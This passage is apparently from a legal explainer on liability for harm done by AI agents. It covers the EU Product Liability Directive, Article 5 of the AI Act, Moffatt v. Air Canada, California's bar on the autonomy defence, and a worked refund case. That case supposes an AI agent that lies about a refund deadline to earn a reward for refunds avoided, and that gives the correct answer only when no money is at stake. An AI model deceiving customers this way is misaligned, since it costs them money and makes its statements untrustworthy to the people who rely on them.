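The directive deliberately treats the laptop and the freelancer's files differently. It excludes property only if the owner uses it exclusively for professional purposes, but it excludes data that have any professional use, to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits. Owners who lose data may also get no compensation if they can restore everything from a backup at no cost. Discrimination and breaches of privacy don't trigger liability by themselves.

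PocketOS could not have recovered its losses under these rules, because the directive compensates only natural persons and the lost data were business data. Companies must rely mainly on contracts and national liability law, both of which the directive leaves in place. A customer may recover money for faulty work without claiming that a product was unsafe, as when Deloitte repaid about a fifth of its fee.

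The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the original wording, "after 9 December", which would have excluded products released on the 9th. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to implement the directive in national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, but the recitals treat a substantial modification through a software update as a new release, so an agent first released in 2025 could later come under the new rules.

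Where the directive does apply, it matters little whether an agent erred or deceived, because a claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not intent. According to the recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence may become important in cases about AI.

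Under the European Union directive, records matter more than intent. A court must presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence as required or if the product lacks logging that the law requires, although the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. A manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person, and a list of warnings alone does not make an unsafe product safe.

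### The EU ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative AI practices. The ban has been in place since 2 February 2025, as the German regulator notes in Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. The relevant paragraph, quoted in the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, has four conditions, and all of them must be met:

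1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and lead to a decision that the person would not otherwise have made.
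4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The words "or the effect" seem to make intent unnecessary. The Commission reads them that way, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also concludes that the ban applies even where nobody intended to manipulate. But those words belong to the third condition, and the second still contains the word "purposefully", so an employer could reasonably question whether a technique meets it if nobody intended to manipulate.

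According to the Commission, the purpose to manipulate can come from the AI system itself, even if the provider does not want to manipulate or harm anyone. A technique is purposefully manipulative if someone designed it to undermine a person's free choice or if it "objectively" aims to do so. A system might learn such techniques from its training data or from human feedback that rewards them. The Commission cites the paper by Carroll and colleagues on manipulation for the point about training data. The ban does not apply to merely incidental manipulation, provided the provider has taken appropriate precautions where significant harm is likely.

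This is close to functional intent, although the Commission doesn't use the term. On this reading, the approval-seeking agent that gave a false delivery date could meet the second condition even if its developer never thought about deception.

The guidelines are less clear about honest errors. They treat deceptive techniques as a separate category, to which "purposefully" does not apply. They define these techniques as presenting false or misleading information with the objective or the effect of deceiving people. Read literally, this could include a misread table. But the Commission says that a system that incidentally hallucinates, or generates false content, may fall outside the definition, especially if the provider has warned users, built in safeguards, and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health.

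That result is sensible, but the reasoning is slightly odd, because a provider's precautions don't change whether a particular false statement was deceptive. A court could reach the same result more simply by applying "purposefully" to deceptive techniques as well, and it is free to do so because the guidelines are not binding.

The requirement of significant harm also excludes many workplace cases. The purchasing manager made a decision she would not otherwise have made, but it is less certain that an eleven-day stoppage of a production line amounts to significant harm to a person. The Commission says that the bans should be interpreted narrowly, partly because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

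A fine doesn't compensate the person the agent misled. She can complain to the national authority that enforces the ban, but would have to seek compensation under other liability laws. A practice that Article 5 doesn't ban can still be unlawful under consumer, data protection or discrimination law.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada and the autonomy defence

A customer who relies on a chatbot's false statement may have a claim without proving manipulation. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Its reply linked to a page that said customers could not apply after travelling. Moffatt bought two flights at full price, applied for the reduction and didn't get it.

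In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated an incorrect statement about bereavement fares by the airline's chatbot as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline made it negligently, that relying on it was reasonable, and that this reliance caused a loss.

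Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its agents, servants or representatives said, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The tribunal also found that the link to the correct page did not remove the airline's liability, because customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another.

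Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for the flights and would have paid C$979.48 with the reduced fare. The tribunal awarded the C$650.88 difference plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

Moffatt's claim against Air Canada did not require anyone to explain why the airline's chatbot gave the wrong answer. Air Canada supplied no information about how the chatbot worked, and the tribunal asked only whether the airline had taken reasonable care to make its statements accurate. A customer with a similar claim doesn't need to establish whether a wrong answer was an error or deception, which an investigator may need repeated experiments to determine.

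The decision has limits as a guide to agents. Business Law Today points out that it did not come from a court. Air Canada relied on contract terms that it never produced, so a company that produced such terms might do better. A professional buyer who knew that an agent's answers were unverified might also find it harder to show that relying on them was reasonable.

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The governor signed the bill in October 2025, and the rule has applied since January 2026. The bill's sponsor calls it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

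The rule removes one excuse but doesn't make companies liable for everything an agent does. A defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and other people's fault. For example, if the clerk's agent sends money to a fraudster, her company can't plead that the agent acted on its own, but it can show that the supplier ignored two warnings that someone had broken into its email account.

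Foreseeability will probably be harder to separate from autonomy. A company might argue that no reasonable person could have predicted what its agent did, which sounds much like saying that the agent acted alone. But foreseeability depends on what people could have known and prevented, so evidence of similar failures in earlier tests would weaken the company's argument, no matter how independently the agent acted.

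According to the legislative analysis in the California Legislature's *AB 316*, existing state law holds people responsible for the results of their wilful acts and for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care. A company can therefore be liable whether it carelessly lets an agent misinform customers or tells it to lie, although telling it to lie is much worse.

### One refused refund, three findings

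Suppose a training company gives full refunds to customers who cancel at least 30 days before a course. A customer who has paid €300 asks to cancel 40 days before. The company's AI refund agent tells her the deadline was 60 days, so she gives up, misses the course and later discovers the real policy.

An investigation into an agent that gave a wrong refund deadline could produce any of three findings. The agent may have used last year's policy page by mistake. It may have lied to save money, because the company rewards it for every refund it avoids and repeated runs show that it gives the correct deadline whenever no refund is at stake. Or it may have misinformed one group more often, giving the wrong deadline in 8% of conversations in Polish and 2% of those in German.

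No single country has all the laws described above, so the table applies each one as if it governed the case.

| Question | It misread the policy | It lied to save money | It misinformed one group more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the customer recover her €300? | Probably, if the company was careless and she reasonably relied on the answer | Probably, on the same grounds | Probably, on the same grounds |
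| Can the company blame the agent's autonomy? | No | No | No |
| Does the Product Liability Directive help her? | No, she lost only money | No | No |
| Does Article 5 of the AI Act apply? | Probably not, if the company took precautions | Possibly, if the harm was significant | Not because of the difference between groups alone |
| Could discrimination law apply? | Not on this finding | Only if it lied to one group more often | Yes, depending on the country and the group |
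| What should the company repair? | The policy page that the agent uses | The reward, and the agent's freedom to state the deadline in its own words | The cause of the higher error rate in Polish |

The customer's claim is much the same whether the agent lied or made a mistake. She lost €300 because she relied on a false statement, and compensation should put her where she would have been with the right answer. She doesn't need to prove that the agent lied, though proof might strengthen her case.

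A finding that the agent lied matters more to the regulator and to the company's managers. A single loss of €300 seems unlikely to count as significant harm under Article 5, but the harm might be significant if the agent misled thousands of people or took money they needed for rent. A lie by the agent also doesn't establish that the company committed fraud, which normally depends on what people knew. If managers had seen the pattern and kept the reward because it saved money, the company would be in a much weaker position.

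If an agent makes more mistakes in one language, such as Polish, the difference may be discriminatory because language can serve as a proxy for national or ethnic origin. Whether it is unlawful depends on the applicable law. US employment law, as in *Mobley v. Workday*, allows claims over unequal effects without proof of intent, but the same rule doesn't necessarily cover customers. The AI Act bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. That list doesn't include speaking a particular language, and making more mistakes in a language is not the same as exploiting its speakers.

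The company's duty to look for other victims also depends on the kind of failure. If the agent misread an old page, the company can search for conversations in which the agent used that page. If the agent lied, its excuses may have varied, so the company should review every refusal. To find a difference in how the agent treated groups, the company has to examine successful conversations too, because it can't calculate an error rate from complaints alone.

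Suppose the agent handled 1,000 conversations in Polish and 9,000 in German, and misinformed 80 Polish speakers (8%) and 180 German speakers (2%). If each lost €300, the company owes them €78,000 in total. Updating the policy page might halve both error rates. That would spare 130 people in the next 10,000 conversations, but Polish speakers would still get the wrong deadline four times as often. If the company instead only lowered the Polish rate to 2%, the error rates would be equal, but the agent would still misinform 200 people.
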